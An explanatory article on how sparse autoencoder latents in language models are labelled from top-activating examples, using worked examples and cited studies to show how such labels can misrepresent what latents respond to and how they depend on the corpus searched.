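# How top-activating examples can mislead about what dictionary latents do

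## What is a dictionary latent, and how does it get its label?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that splits the internal activity of a language model into thousands, sometimes millions, of units. Researchers call each unit a latent, or often a feature, and the whole set a dictionary. They study latents to learn which concepts a model represents while it processes text.

After training, a latent has only an index number. Its label usually comes from a handful of passages on which the latent reaches its highest values. If twenty such passages all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, it becomes "the Golden Gate Bridge latent". But these passages are a small and unusual sample. The latent may respond to something other than the bridge on the far more numerous passages where it fires weakly, and it may stay at zero on many texts about the bridge. A search through other kinds of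 text might also have put different passages at the top.

### From token to latent

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a series of layers, each of which changes it, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens. By the middle layers, the vector for "bridge" also reflects which bridge it is and what kind of document mentions it.

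The individual numbers in such a vector are hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found a single neuron (one entry in the vector) in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model gives each concept its own direction, a particular combination of many entries, and so represents more concepts than the vector has entries.

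An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. It converts the vector into what Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe as a larger, sparser representation. Its first half, the encoder, computes one activation for each latent. For a latent with weights w and bias b, the activation on a token with vector x is

a = ReLU(w · x + b)

The product w · x measures how far x points in the latent's direction. The bias b is typically negative and works as a threshold, because ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. If b is −2.0, a token with w · x = 3.2 gives an activation of 1.2, while a token with w · x = 1.5 gives −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero, so the latent is inactive on that token.

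The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from the latents that fired. Each latent i has an output direction dᵢ, and the rebuilt vector is

x̂ = b_dec + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

where b_dec is a fixed offset and every silent latent contributes nothing. Training adjusts the weights to shrink two quantities together: the squared difference between x and x̂, and a penalty on the size of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. Some SAEs do without the penalty and simply keep the k largest activations on each token; Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used that design with k = 32.

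In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired per token. The rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals.

This training objective doesn't include concepts or words. Training keeps a latent if it helps reconstruct vectors using few active latents, whether or not a person could say what it tracks, so the label has to come from outside training.

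### How a latent gets its label

Automated labelling dates from May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write descriptions of individual neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. OpenAI released labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons with its announcement of the same title. A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction of a neuron's activity. Over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. Researchers later applied the method to latents.

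1. Run a large collection of text, the corpus, through the language model and the SAE.
2. Record the latent's activation on every token.
3. Rank the passages by the highest activation in each, and keep the strongest few. These are the top-activating examples.
4. Show them, with the active tokens marked, to a person or a language model, and ask what they have in common. The answer, cut down to a phrase, is the label.
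5. Give the label alone to another language model, together with passages that played no part in step 4, and ask which of them activate the latent. Its success rate is the detection score.

There are three reasons for step 3. A latent that fires on a few tokens in a thousand would hardly appear in a random sample, so someone has to search for passages that activate it. Templeton and colleagues treat the maximally activating passages as the most extreme instances of whatever the latent represents. Large activations also account for a large share of the rebuilt vector in the decoder formula.

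Some labelling methods use more than the top-activating examples. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) recorded activations over 10 million tokens and gave the labelling model 40 passages of 32 tokens each, sampled from a broader range of activations. They put the cost of labelling a million latents at $200. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe a method that uses 10 random passages on which the latent fires and 10 on which it does not. Their experiments mostly reused existing labels, but when they compared datasets, they relabelled the 200 latents with the largest differences to guard against bad labels.

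Most people who read labels read them on Neuronpedia, a public website with search over 50,000,000 latents and other vectors. Its documentation page *SAE Features* describes the standard labelling method, in which the site's operators showed the top activations of many latents to GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 and asked for an explanation. One of the site's labelling methods gives the model only the top-activating token and 24 tokens around it. A typical entry is latent 26625 in an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, which GPT-4o mini labelled "technical descriptions of user interfaces and their functionalities". The page's examples come from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens in all.

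Neuronpedia has a tool that lets visitors type in their own text and see whether a latent fires. The site's makers, Johnny Lin and Joseph Bloom, explain in their launch post, *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*, that they offer it because "maximum activating examples can be misleading." The tool helps only readers who think to use it, though, and someone who searches the site by label sees the label first.

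### Mostly zeros, and two ways to sample the rest

A top-activating sample can leave out almost all of the tokens on which a latent fires. In the SAEs from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), latents that recurred after retraining from a different random start fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, and latents that did not recur fired on 0.18%. At the lower rate, a latent would fire on about 5,700 of 3.1 million tokens, and the twenty strongest activations would make up about 0.35% of those.

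Some latents are exceptions to this sparsity; *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies latents that fire on more than 10%, or even 50%, of tokens. But an ordinary latent's activation is usually zero, and Paulo and colleagues compare its activations to zero-inflated data, which have a tall spike at exactly zero and a separate distribution for all other values.

A latent's activations tend to cluster near the low end of their range. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) includes a histogram of 128,000 activations of one latent, of which 99% are smaller than 0.00002 and the rest form a long tail of larger values. That autoencoder had no sparsity penalty, so its tiny values roughly correspond to the zeros in an SAE, but the long tail is the part that matters for labels.

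An invented example makes the shape easier to handle. Say a latent is silent on 4,990 of 5,000 tokens and takes these values on the other ten:

0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.3, 2.1, 4.6, 10.0

Activations are commonly stated as a share of the maximum, so the token at 2.1 is at 21%. Eight of the ten activations are below a quarter of the maximum, and a labeller who sees only the top two, at 4.6 and 10.0, sees none of these eight.

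Researchers who want to see more than the top have two standard schemes. Quantile sampling sorts the activations and cuts them into groups of equal size. Interval sampling cuts the range from zero to the maximum into bands of equal width, however few activations a band holds. With five groups or bands and one random draw from each, the ten values give:

| Scheme | Groups or bands | A possible draw |
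|---|---|---|
| Quantile sampling | {0.2, 0.3}, {0.4, 0.5}, {0.7, 0.9}, {1.3, 2.1}, {4.6, 10.0} | 0.3, 0.4, 0.9, 1.3, 4.6 |
| Interval sampling | 0–2: seven values; 2–4: {2.1}; 4–6: {4.6}; 6–8: none; 8–10: {10.0} | 0.5, 2.1, 4.6, 10.0 |

Quantile sampling always returns at least three values below 1, because most of the activations are below 1. Interval sampling always returns the three strongest values and only one of the seven weakest. Quantile sampling has a one-in-two chance of selecting the token at 0.3, while interval sampling has a one-in-seven chance.

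Interval sampling also depends heavily on the single highest value. If a larger corpus added one token with an activation of 40, each band would be 8 wide and nine of the eleven activations would fall into the lowest band, but the quantile groups would barely change.

Papers use these names inconsistently. Bricken and colleagues used 11 evenly spaced intervals and Templeton and colleagues used linearly spaced "activation buckets", both of which are interval sampling. Yet Paulo and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues as an example of sampling from quantiles, and Paulo and Belrose cite Templeton and colleagues the same way. Checking how a paper divided the activation range is safer than relying on the name it uses.

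### Specificity and sensitivity

A latent can fail to match its label by firing where the concept is absent or by not firing where the concept is present. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) describes the ideal as a unit that fires on "all and only" the texts that refer to the concept.

Take a latent with the label "bridges" and 10,000 passages that someone has checked by hand. The counts are invented.

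| | Passage about bridges | Passage not about bridges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Latent silent | 120 | 9,780 | 9,900 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Specificity is the share of the latent's activations on which the concept is present, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Sensitivity is the share of passages containing the concept on which the latent fires, here 80 out of 200, or 40%. Top-activating examples are evidence only about specificity, and they show only the activations most favourable to it. They all come from the "fires" row, and even a complete list of that row would not show the 120 bridge passages on which the latent did not fire. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports many interpretable latents with poor sensitivity.

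"Specificity" can confuse readers who know statistics, because interpretability researchers use it for P(concept present | latent active), which statisticians call precision. In statistics, specificity is the share of concept-free cases on which the detector doesn't fire, here 9,780 out of 9,800, or 99.8%. That figure is nearly useless for anything as sparse as a latent, since a latent that fired on a random 1% of passages would still reach about 99%.

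Specificity and sensitivity both depend on how strongly a latent must activate to count as firing. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent that responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, a more than 600-fold enrichment. The share of Arabic tokens was 25% where the latent was barely active and 98% where its activation exceeded 5. A researcher who ignores weak activations can therefore report a much higher specificity for the same latent, but sensitivity falls because some Arabic tokens activate it only weakly.

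They also depend on who or what decides whether the concept is present. For Arabic script, character codes are enough to decide most cases. For a subject such as neuroscience there is no mechanical test, and Templeton and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate each activating text from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match).

### A wrong label or a muddled latent

If the 20 passages that activated the "bridges" latent without mentioning a bridge turn out to be about tunnels and ferries, the latent is sound and the label is too narrow. Templeton and colleagues describe a similar latent, which fires on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes, and "transit infrastructure" fits it well. A broader label fixes the specificity but may lower the measured sensitivity, because the latent is now expected to fire on every passage about trains as well.

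If the 20 passages are instead about pastry, chess openings and Welsh place names, rewording the label won't help, because the latent doesn't follow a single concept. Bricken and colleagues suggest this can happen when training leaves a latent at a slight angle to the correct direction. A passage full of the intended concept still produces a large w · x, so the top-ranked passages all seem to share that concept. An unrelated passage whose vector happens to point in the direction of the tilt produces a small w · x, just enough to clear the threshold.

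The two faults look identical in a table of counts, and weak off-label activations are not necessarily a fault. Templeton and colleagues list several possible causes, including a slightly wrong label, an SAE that failed to separate two concepts, and interference between directions that are not quite at right angles. They also say that the model may use activation strength to represent confidence, or that a latent may fire strongly on central cases and weakly on related ones. In either case, the weak activations carry information that a short label leaves out.

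A detection score can be low because the latent is muddled, because the labeller wrote a poor label, or because the concept is real but hard to put into a phrase, so a low score does not identify the fault either. OpenAI had already suggested that neurons, too, might represent concepts that people have no words for.

Paulo and Belrose tried to avoid the problem by not using a label. In their intruder test, a judge sees five short passages, four that activate the latent and one that does not, and has to pick the one that does not. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. On 56 latents from a very small model, SmolLM2 135M, human judges averaged 65%. Their accuracy was above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven, which is so close to chance that no label could be expected to describe those latents well. The judges were the researchers, so these figures are rough.

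If a latent passes this test but its label fails, the fault is probably in the label. This is not certain, because the four activating passages in each round all come from the same tenth of the latent's activations, ranked by strength, so a latent that activated strongly on bridges and weakly on pastry could pass every round.

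## Why can the strongest activations give the wrong picture?

Suppose a latent fires 10,000 times in a corpus and a labeller reads the 20 strongest examples, or 0.2% of its activations. Opinion polls work with far smaller shares because pollsters choose people at random, but the labeller chose these passages for being extreme. Anything that makes an activation larger will be more common among the 20 than among the other 9,980.

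Reading more of the top examples may not help. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) still treats the 10 highest-activating sentences as the standard material for writing a label, and *Circuit Insights* (2025) mentions earlier work in which using more than 5 to 10 top samples brought little improvement. The pattern in the top samples might also hold at weaker activations, or it might hold only near the top, and a labeller who reads only top samples can't tell which.

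### Volcanoes and earthquakes

The encoder formula, a = ReLU(w · x + b), is enough to produce a badly misleading list. Take a latent with w of length 1 and b = −0.3, and two concepts, volcanoes (A) and earthquakes (B). A passage about volcanoes adds a vector of length 1 that points exactly along w. A passage about earthquakes adds a vector of the same length at an angle of about 66° to w, which is a cosine of 0.4. If nothing else in the passage affects the latent, the activations are:

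- volcanoes: 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7
- earthquakes: 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1

If earthquakes are ten times as common as volcanoes, about 909 of every 10,000 activations are on volcanoes and 9,091 are on earthquakes, but every volcano example still ranks above every earthquake example. The labeller sees 20 volcanoes and writes "volcanoes", although about 91% of the activations are on earthquakes. The first earthquake appears at about example 910.

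Sampling from a wider range of top activations only partly fixes this. MaxAct\*, a labelling method that *Circuit Insights* uses as a baseline, draws 15 examples at random from the strongest 1,000. In this example, 91 of those 1,000 would be earthquake examples, and about one set of 15 in four would contain none of them. *DECODE* (2026) ranks the activations by strength and takes five examples from each quarter, which would give about two volcano examples and eighteen earthquake examples.

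Real activations don't take just two values, but the result doesn't depend on the gap between 0.7 and 0.1. Suppose activations for both concepts follow exponential distributions, in which larger values are steadily rarer, with an average of 0.2 for volcanoes and 0.1 for earthquakes. Many earthquake examples would then have higher activations than many volcano examples. About 17 of the top 20 would still be volcanoes, because doubling the average makes very high activations much more common.

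### Three ways to count

It doesn't follow that "volcanoes" is simply the wrong label. How much of the latent's activity belongs to volcanoes depends on how one adds it up. For every volcano there are ten earthquakes, so the sums are:

| Measure | One volcano | Ten earthquakes | Volcanoes' share | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 1 | 10 | 9% | When the latent fires, what is the text probably about? |
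| Summed activation | 0.7 | 1.0 | 41% | Where does the latent's total output come from? |
| Summed squared activation | 0.49 | 0.10 | 83% | Where does the latent weigh most in the rebuilt vectors, if size is squared as in the training error? |

The number of activations matters to anyone who uses the latent as an alarm, because ten out of eleven alarms would be about earthquakes. Summed activation is a better guide to the latent's average effect. Over a large body of text, volcanoes account for 41% of what the latent adds to the rebuilt vectors. Squaring the activations gives one activation of 0.7 the same weight as 49 activations of 0.1. A topic's share of the squared total is only a rough guide to how much error the latent removes on that topic, which also depends on the other latents that fire on the same token.

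Cubing the activations raises the volcanoes' share to 97%, and higher powers bring it closer to the 100% that the labeller saw. A list of top examples therefore favours strong activations even more than squaring does.

There is some reason to think the model, too, treats large and small activations differently. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes neurons that work the same way, in which a high value means concept A is present and a low value means B is present without A. Later computation can separate the two cases fairly easily. If it does, "volcanoes" describes fairly well how the model uses the latent, but is a poor description of when the latent fires.

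### Where the overlap comes from

A cosine of 0.4 suggests that the concepts are related, because chance alone would rarely produce one that high. Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, and *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a synthetic test with 16,384 directions in such a space, reports interference of only about 0.15 between them.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small trained networks give concepts that tend to occur together perpendicular directions if there is room. If there isn't, training places the directions as close together as possible, and with even less room, it merges them into one. Volcanoes and earthquakes often appear on the same page, so they are likely candidates for close or merged directions.

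The SAE can also create the overlap by itself. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested SAEs on toy data in which the true directions were exactly perpendicular. SAEs that allowed too few active latents still mixed correlated concepts into one latent. The results were noisier but showed the same pattern when the true directions overlapped slightly.

It is less clear whether the 0.1 on earthquakes is an error. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) treats such overlap as harmful interference that makes spurious activations more likely as the cosine rises. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that a network can arrange correlated concepts so that the interference reinforces the signal. In that case, a faint volcano signal in a text about earthquakes could be useful, because volcanoes are more likely to come up there than in a text about tax law.

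### What a firing threshold removes

Some SAEs remove weak activations altogether. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, replaced ReLU with a function called JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own positive threshold θ. With z = w · x + b, the activation is

a = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

If θ is 0.2, earthquakes, at 0.1, give zero, and volcanoes stay at 0.7. Lowering b to −0.5 would also bring earthquakes to zero, but it would reduce volcanoes to 0.5. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that in a ReLU latent, b determines both whether the latent fires and the point from which its strength is measured. A jump at θ allows the two to be set separately.

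The threshold depends only on the size of z, not on what produced it. A passing mention of a volcano might add a vector of length 0.45 along w, which gives z = 0.15 and therefore an activation of zero. The threshold raises the length that a volcano vector must exceed to activate the latent from 0.3 to 0.5. An unusually strong earthquake vector, of length 1.5, gives z = 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 and still activates the latent. So the threshold makes the latent more specific to volcanoes here, but also less sensitive to them.

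Training doesn't set a latent's threshold to match a concept either. In the method of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, each active latent adds a fixed penalty to the loss, and a latent's threshold rises as long as this lowers the total penalty by more than it raises the reconstruction error.

A latent with a threshold can still activate weakly. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), the median activation in one layer of Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, was 1.67 times the latent's threshold. With θ = 0.2, the median would be 0.33, less than half the value for volcanoes.

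### Other routes to a wrong label

Top examples can mislead even when a latent's weak activations contain no second concept. The strongest activations may occur only when several cues appear together. Suppose a recipe adds 0.5 to w · x, French text adds another 0.5, and b is −0.3 as before. Either cue alone gives an activation of 0.2 and both together give 0.7, so the top examples are French recipes. A labeller would naturally write "French recipes", although the latent also fires on English recipes and French legal notices.

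Near-duplicate passages can also crowd out other examples. Large text collections contain many copies of licences, cookie notices and standard legal wording. Copies produce almost the same vectors and therefore almost the same activations, so if one copy ranks near the top, the rest rank beside it. Forty copies of one notice would make up only 0.4% of 10,000 activations, but they could fill all of the top 20 places.

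It can be hard to tell from a label whether near-duplicate texts crowded a latent's top examples. In *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026), a language model labeled one latent as requiring an exact title phrase about "standard import values" for fruit and vegetables. The latent may well track only that phrase. But a latent for import rules in general could get the same label if copies of that title crowded its examples. Removing near-duplicates before ranking would help distinguish the two cases.

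Readers can also find a pattern in almost any small set of examples. If 1,000 possible descriptions, such as "mentions a number" or "written in the past tense", are each true of half of all texts, about 31 of them will fit any five random texts, and about one will fit any ten. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of an older Google language model, annotators looked for patterns in sentences that strongly activated a given direction. They often disagreed about whether a set had a pattern, and some found patterns much more readily than others. The paper suggests that annotators imagined some of the patterns.

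Language models make similar mistakes when they label latents. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent labelled "third-person singular verbs" on Neuronpedia. Texts written to fit the label did not activate the latent, which responded instead to the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the label fit the trigger, but so would many narrower labels. The paper uses the case to promote its labelling method, but anyone can repeat the test by typing in a few sentences.

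Even a real pattern in a latent's top-activating examples may not be evidence that the SAE learned anything. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs whose encoders stayed frozen at random values, so each latent responded to a random direction. Roughly 30% of these latents still scored above 0.7 on automated interpretability. Texts that strongly activate a random direction can apparently have enough in common to support a label.

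Top examples never include texts on which the latent is inactive. If all 20 contain the word "bank" in passages about rivers, the latent might respond to "bank" anywhere or only to riverbanks, and testing it on a passage about a bank loan would help show which. A random inactive passage is unlikely to help, because it will seldom contain the word. Paulo and colleagues found that most latents are active in less than 0.1% of the data, so the remaining text is extremely varied. They expect labels that rely heavily on activating examples to become less precise as SAEs grow and their latents become rarer and more specific. A latent can also be inactive on most of the texts that its label describes. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* shows eight latents with interpretability scores above 0.9 and a measured sensitivity of zero, although the way the test passages began may explain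 three of the zeros.

### Earlier work on image networks

Researchers studying image networks ran into these problems before anyone trained an SAE on a large language model. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined neuron 3b:379 in the image classifier InceptionV1. They believed it detected curves of a particular orientation, but many of the images that activated it most strongly were clocks. Someone who looked only at those images might have called it a clock neuron.

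Cammarata therefore drew a fixed number of images from each band of activation and sorted more than 800 of them by hand, without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. The strong activations were reliably curves, but they were too rare to see on a plot of frequency. The neuron fired in 11% of cases, usually very weakly. When the team weighted each activation by its size, which corresponds to the summed activation in the volcano example, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. The team then traced which parts of each image had activated the neuron and found subtle curves in many of the images that Cammarata had not classed as curves. For this neuron, the weak activations were mostly fainter versions of the strong ones.

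A year later, the same approach gave a different answer for CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) labelled more than 1,500 images across the activation range of several neurons. One neuron responded to East Africa. Its strongest activations were on flags, country names and other national symbols, while its medium activations, which were much more common, seemed to be mostly about people's ethnicity. The paper's explanation resembles the volcano example, in that a flag gives strong evidence about a region but seldom appears, while any picture of a person gives weak evidence.

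It was the first neuron the team had studied closely in which the subject changed so sharply between medium and strong activations. The change was more gradual in their Donald Trump neuron. Over 90% of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, and it fired more weakly for associates such as Mike Pence.

The team pointed out that these plots show specificity but not sensitivity, because relevant images that fail to activate a neuron are hard to find among the enormous number with activations near zero. For the Trump neuron, the team therefore also collected photographs of named public figures and measured the neuron's response to each.

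*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later applied SAEs to the same image classifier. It presents five latents, one from each early layer, that are quite interpretable across their whole range of activations. The researchers thought these were typical but did not test that systematically.

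## Does the label depend on which texts were searched?

The label often depends on which texts were searched. Top-activating examples can come only from the searched corpus, and two corpora can yield such different examples that a careful reader would write unrelated labels for the same unit.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* gave the first clear demonstration that a label can depend on which texts were searched. The researchers took the vector that BERT's final layer produces for a whole sentence and called each entry a neuron. Their sentences came from four datasets: QQP (questions from Quora), QNLI (questions paired with sentences that may answer them), Wikipedia and books. For each neuron, they ranked each dataset's sentences separately by activation, and annotators read the top sentences and noted any pattern.

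The paper uses neuron 221 to illustrate the problem. The neuron's top sentences from QQP (a dataset of Quora questions), QNLI and books each showed a pattern. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, calls the three descriptions of the neuron based on these patterns confident but mutually incompatible. Someone who had searched only QQP would have had no reason to doubt the description based on it.

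Annotators reviewed the top-activating examples for 25 neurons in each of four datasets and found a pattern in 80% of these sets, or about 3.2 sets per neuron. They found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron on average, so most patterns did not carry over from one dataset to another. Few of the trends the researchers found in individual tokens held in all four datasets.

Annotators found patterns in only 14% of 29 sets of random sentences, so they were not seeing patterns everywhere. But they found patterns for 82% of 33 random directions, which nobody had reason to think were meaningful, compared with 80% for neurons. The study therefore gives no sign that neurons produce patterns more often than random directions do. The paper gives no confidence intervals, as the review points out. If 14% means four of the 29 sets, a 95% interval would run from about 4% to 32%, still far below 80%.

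### Why a random direction can look meaningful

The paper proposes three causes. First, each dataset covers a narrow slice of possible English sentences, and BERT places these slices in different regions of its vector space. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore lie at the edge of a different region in each dataset. Second, sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors. Sentences at the edge of a region tend to be neighbours, so they resemble one another whichever direction is chosen. Third, annotators readily see patterns, although the 14% for random sentences suggests that this accounts for only a small part of the result.

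The label can depend on which texts were searched. Suppose Quora questions score between −2 and 1 along some direction, with questions about diets at the top, and sentences from books score between 0 and 3, with farewells at the top. Searching only Quora would give the label "diets", and searching only books would give "farewells". Searching both together would also give "farewells", because the highest-scoring sentences all come from books. The direction might represent neither diets nor farewells.

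The paper distinguishes three kinds of concept direction. A global direction tracks the same concept in any text, a dataset-level direction tracks it only within one dataset, and a local direction tracks it only in a small region of the vector space. A second dataset is a good test for a dataset-level pattern. A local pattern can fail even within the first dataset, because it may disappear further down the ranking, as "volcanoes" did.

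### From BERT neurons to SAE latents

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) attributes the BERT result to "subtle polysemanticity", meaning that a neuron responds to several concepts and different datasets bring out different ones. If that were the whole explanation, SAEs should remove much of the problem, because they are meant to find latents that each follow one concept. SAEs would help less if the patterns come from similar sentences clustering together, since similar texts will have similar vectors in any useful language model.

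The rates from the BERT study may not hold for latents, because latents differ from neurons. Templeton and colleagues found that randomly chosen latents were more interpretable and more specific than randomly chosen neurons. They also compared latents from their smallest SAE with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the latents, the most correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The latents also didn't correlate strongly with single entries of the vector passed between layers, which are the closest counterpart to BERT's "neurons".

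An entry in a BERT vector has some value on every sentence, so every dataset yields 20 top-activating sentences, even if the dataset contains nothing relevant. A latent is usually zero, so it may return no examples from such a dataset, and the labeller can then see that the dataset may be unsuitable.

The labelling procedure does carry over, and SAE training does not prevent misleading labels if the searched corpus is narrow. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a study of image SAEs, notes that the reconstruction objective does not explicitly guarantee how latents behave outside the training data. Even latents that accurately detect an unseen concept may cover only part of it.

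### Four corpora, four labels

In July 2026, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* ran a similar test on latents. It used SAEs for two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model. Both SAEs were trained on the Pile, a large collection that includes web pages, books, academic writing and code. The researchers searched 10,000 passages of 32 tokens from each of the Pile, C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia and GitHub code. For each corpus, Google's Gemini Flash labeled a latent from the ten passages that activated it most strongly, or from fewer if fewer activated it.

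Of the 258 Pythia latents that fired in at least one corpus, 190 fired in all four. For Apertus, 189 of 264 did. A labeller with only the Wikipedia sample would have had no examples for 43 of the Pythia latents. The samples were also small. Only 143 of the 258 Pythia latents had at least ten activating passages in the Pile sample, so for the rest, the "top" examples included every activating passage in that sample.

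The paper prints the labels for four latents, shortened here:

| Latent | Pile | C4 | Wikipedia | GitHub code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 7223 | bacterial species | diseases, viruses, bacteria | diseases and infections | computer viruses |
| Pythia 3070 | products, services, technical processes | promotional text for businesses | disclosures and directives | assembly language comments |
| Apertus 63699 | headings and introductions | physical properties of objects | attributed statements and beliefs | assembly language |
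| Apertus 4081 | titles and headings | the end of a phrase | passive voice with "by" | assembly language comments |

A broader label, such as "viruses and infections", would cover all four entries for latent 7223, but no such label is obvious for the other three latents. Their labels from the code corpus all mention assembly language, although the latents come from two different models and have little in common on the other corpora. The code sample probably contained a lot of assembly language. If so, these labels describe the corpus at least as much as the latents.

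The researchers picked these four as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how often labels change. The study also measures label similarity more generally, by converting labels into vectors and taking the cosine between them. Across corpora, the average for Apertus latents was 0.824. But the four labels for latent 4081, which share no obvious concept, scored 0.814. Either most labels changed almost as much as those of latent 4081, or the measure barely distinguishes related labels from unrelated ones.

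### How far the scores move

The study's main subject is the score that a label receives. It measures stability with the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent)

An ICC of 1 means that each latent keeps its score when the researchers change some part of the procedure. An ICC near 0 means that a latent's score under one condition says almost nothing about its score under another. The researchers also estimated how much each choice contributed to the total variance. For the detection score, the results were:

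| What the researchers varied | ICC, Pythia | ICC, Apertus | Share of variance, Pythia | Share of variance, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.15 | 0.41 | 60% | 46% |
| Which 10 of the top 100 passages | 0.18 | 0.07 | 20% | 17% |
| Labelling model | 0.75 | 0.85 | 11% | 9% |
| Wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 | 8% | 13% |
| Design of the SAE | – | – | 1% | 15% |

The shares are approximate, and the paper's main text gives slightly different ones, including 50% for the corpus on Apertus. In both sets, the corpus mattered more to detection scores than any other choice, including the design of the SAE, which researchers often want to compare. But when a judge had to predict the strength of activation, the random choice of passages accounted for about half of the variance and the corpus for just under 40%.

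Averaging hides most of these changes in score. On Pythia, the mean detection score ranged only from 0.655 on the Pile to 0.688 on code, because some latents' scores rose while others fell.

A correct label can still have an unstable score, because the latent may follow a concept that is obvious in one corpus and rare in another. The researchers accept this, but they found poor agreement even between the Pile and C4, which are both general text, and they attribute that to sampling noise. The detection test also used only ten activating and ten random passages per latent.

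A latent's scores can change even when its label barely does. For Pythia latent 2208, five draws of passages from the same corpus produced nearly identical labels about algebraic equations, but the scores for predicted strength ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Apertus latent 63699 showed the reverse, with four very different labels that had detection scores of 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.65. The ICC figures are therefore good evidence that scores depend on the corpus, but weak evidence about how often labels do, which has to be judged by reading the labels side by side.

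### Does a broad corpus solve the problem?

One obvious remedy is to search a corpus that contains many kinds of text. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, studied neurons that promote one particular next word. They argued that their work might avoid the BERT problem because such neurons probably behave consistently across contexts and because their prompts came from the Pile. Of 50 sets of top prompts, none came entirely from one component of the Pile, and the average set drew on 4.3 components.

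That is better than searching Quora alone, because a pattern that holds across news, code and academic papers is less likely to be a quirk of one source. But the Pile has 22 components, so the average set still left out most of them. Neo and colleagues noted that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its maximum only in certain contexts, since the top prompts might then all come from one component.

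Even when the corpus is broad, a label can leave out part of what a latent responds to. The Pile includes code, but the label for Pythia latent 7223 from the Pile sample mentioned only bacteria. The label included computer viruses only when the researchers searched code separately. A larger Pile sample would contain more passages about computer viruses but also more about bacteria, so the passages about computer viruses might still not rank among the ten top-activating examples.

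The top-activating examples are likely to miss a rare context even when it activates the latent as strongly as common ones do. If 1% of a latent's activations come from legal texts, the top 20 examples have only an 18% chance of including a legal text. The labeller would need to read about 230 examples for a 90% chance.

The problem gets much worse if the rarer context also activates the latent more weakly. Suppose 10% of 10,000 activations come from legal texts, and activations follow exponential distributions, as in the second volcano example, but average half as strong in legal texts. Only about one top-20 list in 200 would include a legal text. Making the corpus ten times larger, with the same mixture, would reduce this to about one in 2,000, because a larger corpus raises the activation needed to reach the top 20, and legal texts make up a smaller share of the activations at higher levels.

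A label can also depend on which languages the top examples are in. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) labelled latents using a corpus in several languages, then tested the labels on a wider range of activations. A judge used each label to predict which texts would activate the latent. On average, 85% of the texts it picked did activate the latent, but it found only 64% of all the texts that did. The paper attributes the gap to labels that mainly reflect top examples from one or a few of those languages and miss weaker examples.

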